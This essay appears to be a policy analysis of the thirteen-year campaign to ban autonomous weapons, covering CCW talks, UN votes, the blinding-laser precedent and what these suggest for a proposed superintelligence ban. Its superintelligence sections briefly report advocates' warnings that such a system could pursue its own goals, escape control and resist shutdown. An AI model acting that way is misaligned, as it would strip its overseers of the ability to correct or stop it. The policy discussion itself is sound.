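# The stalled campaign for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, and what it shows about banning superintelligence

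## The campaign against autonomous weapons and the proposal to ban superintelligence

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while campaigners and newspapers call them "killer robots". Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations has sought a treaty to ban them, and around a hundred governments now want legally binding rules of some kind. At the latest conference, in Geneva in November 2026, states pledged to develop new rules within two years but left open whether those rules would be legally binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

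A newer campaign wants states to ban superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Like opponents of autonomous weapons, its supporters are asking governments to give up a powerful technology before it is in general use. Governments have had thirteen years to respond to the campaign against autonomous weapons, and their response is some evidence of how they might treat a proposed ban on superintelligence.

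### Which weapons count as autonomous

The operator of an autonomous weapon needs only to launch it or switch it on. People often confuse these weapons with the remotely piloted drones that armies have flown for decades, which may steer themselves for much of a flight but rely on a human operator to pick the target and fire. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, describes what happens after an autonomous weapon is activated. Its sensors measure heat, movement, shape, speed, weight or radio signals. The weapon compares these readings with a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and attacks when they match. The person who launched it may know the profile, but not necessarily which object will match it, or when.

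Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who spoke to diplomats in Geneva about autonomous weapons in 2015, compares them to a chess program in the essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022). People write the program and press start. After a few moves the board reaches a position nobody has seen before, and the program can work out for itself which piece to take without being conscious or malicious.

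The ICRC's definition does not require AI either. A landmine qualifies because it explodes when a sensor registers weight or movement. Rapid-firing guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship also qualify when in automatic mode, as do some "loitering" munitions, which circle over an area until they detect something to strike. Most autonomous weapons now in service attack objects such as missiles and radars, in places that civilians do not enter, while an operator watches and can call off the attack. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate on their own or lock on to a target already defined for them, and software that helps a human officer decide, however heavily the officer relies on it.

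Other definitions are narrower. Russell excludes antimissile systems because their targets are not people, and *Slaughterbots are here*, a campaign site from the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, covers only weapons that use AI to kill humans. States still disagree about where the boundary should lie.

### What the Campaign asked for in 2013

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. Representatives of seven organisations had founded it in New York the previous October, and Human Rights Watch supplied its first coordinator. Several member groups had helped to win the treaties against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, so they had some reason to think a coalition like this could move governments. The campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on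 developing, producing and using the weapons, through an international treaty and national laws.

A ban is preemptive if states agree to it before what it prohibits is in general use. At the campaign's launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) still spoke of "potential future weapons". Steve Goose, who directed its arms division, wanted a ban before "investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine" made the weapons impossible to stop. The likely reasoning is that governments would find it easier to renounce the weapons before they had paid for factories and trained officers to rely on them, because afterwards they would be giving up a working part of their armies. The campaigners also warned that the first state to deploy the weapons could push others to abandon their restraint, and they named the United States, China, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom as countries already moving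 towards greater autonomy.

On the ICRC's definition, the Campaign was too late to ban autonomous weapons preemptively, because mines and automatic ship guns were in service long before 2013. But the ban was preemptive for the Campaign's actual target, which it called *fully* autonomous weapons. These were machines with full combat autonomy that would have to tell soldiers from civilians on a changing battlefield. Later negotiators could not avoid the question of how much autonomy counts as full autonomy.

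### The legal objections

Much of the argument since then has been about international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Its principle of distinction requires fighters to attack only combatants and military objects, not civilians, and prohibits weapons that by their nature cannot be aimed this way. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the harm the attacker expects to cause civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. To apply the second rule, someone has to weigh two very different things under the circumstances at the time. The Campaign argued that machines lack the judgment and grasp of context to apply either rule, and that fully autonomous weapons would therefore break the law.

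The campaigners also objected that autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap". If a robot killed a family by mistake, a court might look to the commander, the programmer or the maker of one of its many components, and the campaigners saw no clear way to choose among them. They feared that this would leave victims without justice and weaken everyone's incentive to prevent such mistakes.

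The ICRC instead reads the law as addressed to human beings, expressly so in some rules ("those who plan or decide upon an attack"). On this reading, a machine that matches sensor readings to a profile makes no legal decision. The commander who launches it has decided to attack and must answer for that. But the commander has to judge whether the attack is lawful before the weapon's sensors determine its exact target and time. This version of the problem seems to me easier to defend than the Campaign's, because it does not depend on how clever the machine is.

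(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "This version of the problem is easier to defend than the Campaign's, since it does not depend on how clever the machine is.")

Russell reports that American and British delegates defend autonomous weapons by saying that automated target identification can be faster and more precise, and so spare civilians. On accountability, proponents hold that existing law on criminal intent and negligence already covers the people who launch an attack. Russell is unconvinced by the claim about civilians, because it assumes that armies will use autonomous weapons about as often, and in the same settings, as they now use drones. But Russell thinks campaigners made a strategic mistake by focusing on accidental targeting. Russell sees a larger danger in scale, because a small group could release a million cheap weapons at once if none needed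 its own supervisor. That argument appeals to states' concern for their security more than to their conscience, and advocates of a superintelligence ban argue in much the same way.

### The Convention

Governments took the question to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main treaty is a framework, as the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. It contains general provisions, including how to add protocols, and the protocols contain the prohibitions. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

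States join the protocols separately. In July 2023 the Convention had 126 parties, of which 109 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 the one on explosive remnants. Any party may propose a sixth protocol banning autonomous weapons, but it would bind only the states that joined it. The parties, now 128, decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes. Since 2017 they have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name consists of government delegations.

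The Campaign wanted a broader ban than some of these protocols provide. The laser protocol, for example, prohibits use and transfer, but the Campaign also wanted to stop development.

### What a superintelligence ban would forbid

The newer proposal targets only development. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg covered the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports the project. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

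The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead, which is a lower bar. Under either wording, companies could keep building AI tools for medicine, energy or education. The statement gives no technical threshold and names nobody to judge whether its conditions for lifting the prohibition are met, so governments would still have to turn the demand into law. Russell, who signed it, says in the press release that it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Campaign's 2013 demand included no conditions for lifting the ban.

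In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026) goes further and proposes a treaty under which countries would prohibit superintelligence at home, check on one another, and use sanctions and export controls to deter outsiders. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. Miotti argues that a nuclear weapon is a tool, but a superintelligent system would be an agent pursuing its own objectives. Nobody has a method for controlling such an agent, Miotti says, so a country that built one would endanger itself along with everyone else. Miotti also thinks governments could enforce a treaty for now, because very few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are visible from space.

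Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. He proposes that Britain first ban development on its own soil and then gather a coalition of states. Browne and Miotti both hold that no state has an interest in a technology that no one can control. That is plausible if the premise about control is right. But a government that expects to control the system will see it as an advantage rather than a common danger, and its disagreement with Browne and Miotti would then be about engineering as much as diplomacy.

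The fear of losing control also explains why these proposals focus on development. A state can own a weapon without firing it, so a rule against use is worth having even if manufacture is allowed. If a superintelligent system could resist shutdown, as Browne warns, a rule about its use might come too late.

### From one ban to the other

Some people and organisations work on both causes. The Future of Life Institute paid for *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of tiny lethal drones, eight years before it organised the superintelligence statement. Russell helped make the film. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International and criticised the Geneva outcome in November, also signed the statement. These people asked for a second prohibition after watching the weapons talks stall, so they evidently do not regard the first result as decisive.

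The pessimistic argument is that a ban on autonomous weapons was easier to achieve than a ban on superintelligence would be, and the campaign for it has still failed. The reasons for the failure include the military value of the weapons and the veto that each party to the Convention holds, and they apply to superintelligence as well.

Some reject the comparison, arguing that unlike a weapon, which serves the state that owns it, an uncontrollable superintelligence would serve no state. Others draw lessons from the campaign about how to design a ban, such as Russell's suggestions that a ban on autonomous weapons be narrower and be negotiated in a forum where no single government can block it.

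## What the talks produced, and in what sense they failed

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots set out to win a treaty, and thirteen years later there is none. Pessimists about banning superintelligence treat this as a failure and go straight to its causes. But governments did agree on several things, and supporters of a ban might count some of them as progress. Most were agreements to keep talking, though the task they set for delegates changed a good deal.

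### From a report to an expert group, 2012 to 2019

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. They asked governments to prohibit by treaty the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, which they thought might be twenty to thirty years away. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it required senior officials to carry out an extra review of some new systems. The directive banned nothing, but it showed a government restraining itself before the diplomatic talks had begun, so the talks cannot have caused it.

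In a report to the Human Rights Council in the spring of 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a more modest request, that each state declare a moratorium on testing, producing, transferring and using such weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has much the same form, a halt with conditions for ending it. Heyns also wanted a high-level panel to work out the framework. Governments took up neither idea. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention agreed instead to discuss the subject informally for four days the following May.

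The Convention's parties held two more informal meetings, in April 2015 and April 2016. Campaigners wanted negotiations, but these meetings had no power to adopt anything. Diplomats listened to engineers, lawyers and military officers, and the chair wrote a summary. In December 2016 the Convention's Fifth Review Conference made the talks formal by creating the Group of Governmental Experts, which can make recommendations to the parties if no delegation objects. Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because several states had not paid their dues, and the group first met that November.

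Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that the group negotiate a binding instrument, but the United States, Russia and others objected. The group instead agreed on ten guiding principles that year and added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties endorsed the full list that November. According to the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review new weapons for legality and guard against terrorists acquiring them. Another principle protects peaceful uses of the technology from interference. Nearly all of this restated duties that states already had, and none of the principles banned any particular weapon.

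### The 2021 conference and the search for a text

Expectations were higher for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The Non-Aligned Movement, which speaks for more than 100 states, told the conference that a binding instrument was urgently needed. Austria wanted negotiations on prohibitions, and South Africa and New Zealand also asked for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) records that the conference instead gave the expert group a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group had met the week before and failed to agree on a single recommendation.

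*The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn 2021) reports that the American representative called this "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled nothing out. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who spoke for the campaign, called it "a complete failure". Both were describing the text's lack of limits, which suits a government that wants to keep building and gives campaigners nothing to hold it to.

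The talks went worse the following year. In March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda, and the group lost two of its five days and met informally for the rest. In July, according to Human Rights Watch, delegates could not agree on whether to meet for ten or twenty days in 2023.

In November 2023 the parties gave the expert group the more definite task of formulating, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. This wording allowed for either a treaty or a political declaration with no legal force, although supporters of a treaty had wanted the parties to choose. The group did get a draft to work on, a "rolling text" that the Dutch chair circulated from 2024 and revised as the talks went on.

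Support for that draft then grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks the numbers. The organisation is the campaign's monitoring arm, so it has an interest in high numbers, but it lists the statements it relies on. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By the end of that year 46 states had taken this position. Another 26 joined them in March 2026, many through a statement by the African Group, and four more by early September brought the total to 76. Seventy of these were parties to the Convention, a majority of its 128. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the expert group's last session under the mandate ended in September 2026 with an agreed text.

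In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026, a call repeated in Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). By November 2026 the goal had become less ambitious. ABC News was describing 2026 as a deadline for launching negotiations, and *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, urged delegates in a video message to that month's conference to move towards negotiating.

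### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto. Each autumn since 2023, Austria and its co-sponsors have introduced a nonbinding resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on it first, and the full Assembly votes in December.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
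|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

In October 2026, the First Committee voted again, with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Support has been very broad from the start and has hardly changed. Committee totals differ from those in the December vote on the same text partly because of which states are present. In 2024, the total rose from 161 to 166 because five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted in favour in the full Assembly (Podar, 2024, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*).

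The resolutions' requests have become somewhat more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, scientists, industry and others in a report. In 2024 it ordered informal consultations in New York for 2025, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The 2025 resolution called on the Geneva group to finish its elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

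Russia voted no in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it also asked to vote against several paragraphs individually, as its delegate explained in the General Assembly's verbatim record. China and Israel abstained in both years. India was one of the five states that voted against the 2023 resolution, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, but it abstained in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

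The United States voted for the first resolution (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023) and apparently for the second, since it was not among the states that opposed it or abstained. But Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that in November 2025 it opposed a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, after supporting the previous year's version. In the same session, votes against the autonomous weapons resolution in the full Assembly rose from three to six, and the United States very probably cast one of the new ones.

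The earlier American votes show that the tallies are a poor measure of how many states would sign a treaty. The United States had helped to block a binding protocol in Geneva, but it could vote yes in New York in 2023 because the resolution committed it to nothing more than a report. The 150 or 160 votes in favour reflect concern about the weapons, and perhaps a willingness to be seen as concerned.

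### The voluntary declarations

While resisting a treaty, the United States launched an alternative in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It lists good practices that governments endorse without taking on legal duties. Endorsing states say they will test military AI rigorously, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia, China and India had not.

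The declaration forbids no weapon, and it covers much more than autonomous weapons, including software for intelligence or logistics. Opponents of a treaty consider such practices more useful than a ban, because armies can adopt them at once and adjust them as the technology changes. Human Rights Watch considers voluntary commitments inadequate to the danger. Both views have some merit, but the declaration is weak evidence of whether states will give up anything they value, because it consists of practices that careful armies already wanted to follow.

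The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, around sixty governments endorsed a call to action, including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and the United States and China were not among them. These texts committed their signatories to very little, yet the United States and China still stopped endorsing them. This suggests that the treaty's legal force was not the only thing putting them off.

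The UN now has a separate track for military AI in general. In June 2026, states and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss the subject, the first such meeting under UN auspices (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Participants exchanged views but had no mandate to produce rules.

### Who wants a treaty, and why

Automated Decision Research counts 130 states, about two-thirds of the UN's membership, that support a legally binding instrument in general terms. In 2021 Verity Coyle of Amnesty International spoke of "60-odd countries" in favour of a ban, so the number appears to have doubled in five years. Some of that growth is real, but some must come from counting different things. A "binding instrument" is a looser demand than a ban, and a statement by a bloc can add dozens of states that have never spoken on the matter themselves.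 The Non-Aligned Movement had already asked for a binding instrument in 2021 on behalf of more than 100 members.

These states have different reasons. Austria, the most persistent of them, wants a legal framework "with clear red lines" and presents the issue as one of protecting civilians. After voting for the 2023 resolution, Egypt's delegate argued on ethical grounds that an algorithm must not be in full control of a decision to kill, even if it could work out what the law permits, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Pakistan has been a leading advocate of a treaty, but its case has more to do with India. Kahn reported its position that, unless a ban covers every country, it needs autonomous weapons to counter India's. China also officially supports a binding agreement, but campaigners doubt its sincerity because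 the definition it favours would leave out much of what it is building.

A middle group is open to a treaty without insisting on one. Some of the 76 states that accept the Geneva text as a basis for negotiations have never said that the result should be legally binding. Many governments in this position like the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. In July 2022 seven European states proposed a version of it that would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control. Italy said it favoured the approach because it keeps a human element without holding back technology. This suggests that these governments want rules that exclude the worst cases without restricting their own modernisation plans, and they would probably accept either a treaty or a political declaration that did so.

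The third group holds that existing law is enough. In 2021 it included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel. Russia opposes any new rules. The United States has preferred guidance on how to apply existing law, such as a voluntary code of conduct, and India has called a binding instrument premature. At the July 2022 session, all three also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that machines, unlike soldiers, cannot panic. Cuba's delegate replied that the human tendency to panic might be a good thing, and Panama's delegate complained that the meeting was no place to promote arms.

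Support for a legally binding instrument is also weaker among the states most active in the talks, which care most about the outcome and presumably have the most at stake. Twenty-six countries each spoke five or more times in the expert group's formal discussions in March 2026, with Russia speaking most often. By Automated Decision Research's count, 13 of the 26 supported such an instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

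### Four standards of failure

No treaty is in force, and no draft of one is open for signature, so by this standard the campaign has failed so far. It has also lowered its target. In 2013 it demanded a comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons. By 2022 Human Rights Watch was asking states to prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate all the others. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) refers to an instrument "to regulate" autonomous weapons, though it still calls for states to prohibit those that target people. The shift was sensible because a comprehensive ban might have covered many useful defensive systems, but the campaign would now fall short of its original goal even if states agreed to everything it asks for.

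States have not opened negotiations either, though this is a closer call and the two sides read the record differently. The conference of November 2026 told delegates to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, and avoided the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", while conceding that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The wording of the mandates gives the hopeful reading some support, because it has moved closer to a treaty each time. In 2021 the group was to work on "possible measures", in 2023 on "elements of an instrument", and now on an instrument.

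Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had agreed it was enough to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Their criticism is persuasive, at least if the aim is a preemptive ban. States took five years to move from "measures" to "an instrument", whose legal status is still open, while the problem grew. At that pace, a ban may arrive too late to be preemptive.

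The campaign has succeeded most in getting states to voice a norm. In 2012 hardly any government had a position on autonomous weapons. Now most say publicly that humans must keep control over the use of force, and the parties to the Convention, including Russia and the United States, endorsed human responsibility in the 2019 principles. But the norm is still weak. States have not agreed on how much control is enough, and Stop Killer Robots complains that the Geneva text does not deal with weapons that target people, the use that most alarms the public. The governments furthest along in building the weapons are the least willing to turn the norm into a rule.

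A norm like that may still be worth having for weapons. If fifty middling powers don't buy autonomous weapons because of it, there will be fewer of these weapons, even if Russia and the United States go ahead. A similar norm would be worth much less for superintelligence. Browne and Miotti argue that a single uncontrolled system would endanger everyone. If they are right, a superintelligence ban could repeat the weapons campaign's one clear success and still achieve almost nothing, because the hundred states holding back could not have built such a system anyway.

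Restraint in development and use is the hardest of the four standards to judge. By the end of 2021 there were reports of autonomous weapons in combat. A UN report on Libya described the likely use of a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, to hunt retreating fighters, and Kahn mentions similar reports from Azerbaijan's war with Armenia and Israel's fighting with Hamas. The campaign now says that armies are deploying such weapons in Ukraine. Development has not stopped, but activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the weapons had been deployed only in select instances, not widely.

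Thirteen years of diplomatic attention may explain a little of that gap, since a government that has endorsed human responsibility in Geneva has some reason to avoid an embarrassing accident. But a simpler explanation is that weapons able to pick their own targets reliably on a crowded battlefield are difficult to build, and commanders do not trust them yet. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because if commanders are waiting for better machines, the restraint will end when the machines improve.

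## When states have banned a weapon early

Campaigners wanted a treaty before autonomous weapons improved, and they could point to a precedent. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had deployed one in battle. When the ban took effect in 1998, the Red Cross said states had not banned a weapon before its use in battle since 1868, when they prohibited exploding bullets, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

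### The ban on blinding lasers

A laser can destroy an eye by turning the water in its tissue to steam, cooking the tissue, or causing a tiny explosion at the back of the eyeball. The American law professor Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, quotes a researcher who suffered such an explosion in a laboratory accident and heard a pop before streams of blood blocked the view. Doctors cannot restore the lost sight. As a weapon, though, the laser offered little new. Wind and gravity hardly affect the beam, but it travels in a straight line, so a soldier could aim it only at people a rifle could also hit.

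Britain, China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were nonetheless among the countries researching laser weapons, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy 1995). Human Rights Watch reported that the American army had at least ten laser weapons in development and had sent two of them, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War without using them. Watts thinks armies built these systems mainly to disable sensors and optical sights. If so, a rule against blinding people would restrict them less than the number of programmes suggests.

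Sweden had first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The states that drafted the Convention rejected the proposal. They disagreed on whether blinding a soldier counts as unnecessary suffering, and they feared a ban would affect the lasers that armies use to measure distances and mark targets.

The Red Cross revived the proposal by convening four meetings of officials, officers, lawyers and doctors between 1989 and 1991. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to the Convention's delegates, draws on the records of those meetings. Participants predicted that blinding lasers would inevitably spread, including to terrorists and repressive governments, because they were light and easy to carry. They expected rich countries to have them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Other experts described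 the lifelong psychological harm of sudden blindness and the cost of supporting blinded veterans. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), the Red Cross lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck recalled that this evidence persuaded the organisation that it could win international support for a legal rule.

The campaigners had almost no victims to show. The Red Cross did tell reporters about a flash from an Iraqi bunker that instantly blinded an American soldier looking through a rangefinder in Kuwait in 1991. Its posters and brochures used photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. In early 1995, sellers began to advertise two laser weapons that could blind people, and governments found it harder to dismiss such weapons as science fiction.

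The United States was one of the main opponents. Its military lawyers had concluded that blinding enemy soldiers on purpose was lawful. But shortly before the Convention's first review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995, the Pentagon reversed its position, and Defense Secretary William Perry announced a prohibition on using lasers to blind. In Vienna the American delegation said it would join the emerging consensus if the new rule still allowed lasers for targeting, range-finding and countering optical devices.

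Human Rights Watch had lobbied hard in Washington, and it also credits the argument about proliferation, which helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. Both probably mattered. The condition the Americans set in Vienna suggests a more basic reason, which is that the ban required them to give up only some research and let them keep every laser their forces relied on.

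The resulting agreement, the Convention's Protocol IV, prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", even if they also have other combat functions. The ICRC explains that "unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye behind corrective lenses. The definition might not have covered the weapon that hit the soldier in Kuwait, who was looking through an instrument. The protocol does not forbid lasers that kill, and armies may still use lasers to guide bombs, burn out sensors and dazzle people temporarily. They do not break the rule if a laser with another purpose happens to blind someone.

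The parties adopted the protocol by consensus, under the same Convention that now handles autonomous weapons. The consensus rule therefore cannot alone explain why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, since states adopted a preemptive ban under that rule when no government cared enough to object.

The Vienna conference had two main tasks, to tighten the rules on land mines and to consider the laser protocol. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, it completed only the second. The delegates worked on both in the same weeks and under the same rule. The evidence of suffering was far stronger for mines, which were killing thousands of civilians a year, while lasers had hurt hardly anyone. But armies depended on mines and not on blinding lasers.

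A legal scholar's review twenty years after the ban found that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict and no party had violated the protocol. Human Rights Watch suggests that the stigma of a ban may have restrained even countries that never joined. But armies with little use for the lasers might not have used them anyway, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the record since 1995.

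### Whether the precedent fits autonomous weapons

In its 2015 memorandum, Human Rights Watch asked delegates to ban autonomous weapons preemptively, as their predecessors had banned blinding lasers. It listed five concerns that critics had raised about both weapons. One rests on the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" protect people in war where no treaty does. Speakers in Vienna had called blinding lasers abhorrent, and the organisation argued that letting machines make life-and-death decisions also offends the public conscience.

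Both weapons also threatened civilians, and both looked cheap enough to spread. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned in July 2015 that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

The fourth parallel was legal uncertainty. In 1995 governments disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding lasers, but concluded that a specific rule would settle the question. India and Sweden thought the weapons were already illegal and wanted a protocol anyway. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons, by contrast, treat existing law as a reason not to add a rule.

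Finally, both weapons belonged to a technology with many legitimate uses. Japan, Italy and others insisted in Vienna that the ban should not hamper other uses of lasers, and it did not. Armies went on improving laser guidance, and surgeons now use lasers to correct eyesight. This is good evidence that banning one application need not stifle the rest, at least where negotiators can separate that application cleanly.

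Human Rights Watch hoped for a formal negotiating mandate in December 2016 and a finished protocol within another year or two, but states have agreed to neither.

The memorandum acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons are a broad class, whereas blinding lasers are one type of weapon. It also acknowledged that autonomous weapons might revolutionise warfare, while blinding lasers would not have changed it much. Human Rights Watch took this larger potential effect as a reason to ban autonomous weapons more urgently.

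Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who studies new technology in war, replied the same month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She complained that the organisation had not asked how these differences would affect states' willingness to give up autonomous weapons. States knew what they were renouncing in 1995, because the effects of blinding lasers were limited and well understood. They also had substitutes. American forces in Iraq later used "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily, for much the same purpose. Autonomous weapons have no such substitute where a person could not survive or react fast enough.

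Crootof has the stronger argument. A weapon that could transform war may well be more important to ban, but it is also more attractive to own. This is a problem for the argument about proliferation. A government might happily give up a thirty-year lead in blinding people for a promise that nobody will have the weapon, but a thirty-year lead in something that wins wars is worth keeping, even if others catch up in the end.

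The precedent does show that the Convention can produce a preemptive ban and that a rule can single out one military use of a common technology. Crootof still favors new law, ideally a framework convention on autonomous weapons with protocols on accountability, proliferation and other matters.

### Why some bans succeed

One success and one stalled campaign are not much to generalise from, so several scholars have studied a wider range of weapons. Watts reviewed attempts to regulate weapons from poison to nuclear arms and identified six criteria that help predict how states will respond.

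The most important criterion is effectiveness. States rarely give up weapons that can decide a war or reach otherwise protected enemies. Incendiary weapons such as flamethrowers cause terrible burns, but they also reach soldiers inside bunkers, and the Convention only restricts their use. A related criterion is deployment, since armies resist bans on weapons they have already bought and trained with. Medical compatibility matters too. States tolerate wounds that field hospitals know how to treat, and they readily banned weapons that injure with fragments surgeons struggle to find because X-rays don't show them.

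Notoriety, or public revulsion, makes a weapon easier to regulate, as the campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions showed. Novelty has a mixed record. Disruptiveness, the power to upset an existing military or social order, often prompts attempts at a ban that then fail. The crossbow allowed a peasant with little training to kill an armoured knight, and popes prohibited it in 1097 and 1139, but it was in widespread use within decades.

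Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities can outweigh all six criteria, and that states may accept limits on a weapon's use even if they reject a complete ban. A year later, Watts (2016) applied the criteria in *Autonomous weapons* and found signs of both tolerance and resistance to regulation, but thought states were unlikely to agree on a specific, widely ratified rule in the near future. A major reason was uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be.

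Crootof proposes eight factors, which overlap with these but also describe the ban and the coalition behind it. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon

- causes needless suffering,
- cannot distinguish fighters from civilians,
- has not proved its military usefulness, and
- does nothing that other weapons cannot do.

It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, if an earlier treaty covers the weapon, if advocacy groups and the public press for it, and if enough states commit to it, including those that make or use the weapon. In 2015, Crootof combined this list with Watts's into twelve conditions and judged that only one, pressure from civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

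In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth ask whether states want a restriction, which they call desirability, and whether states can make it work, which they call feasibility. Both have worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where Scharre directs studies. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and threats to political or military stability. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons but also far more useful, and states have mostly given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones.

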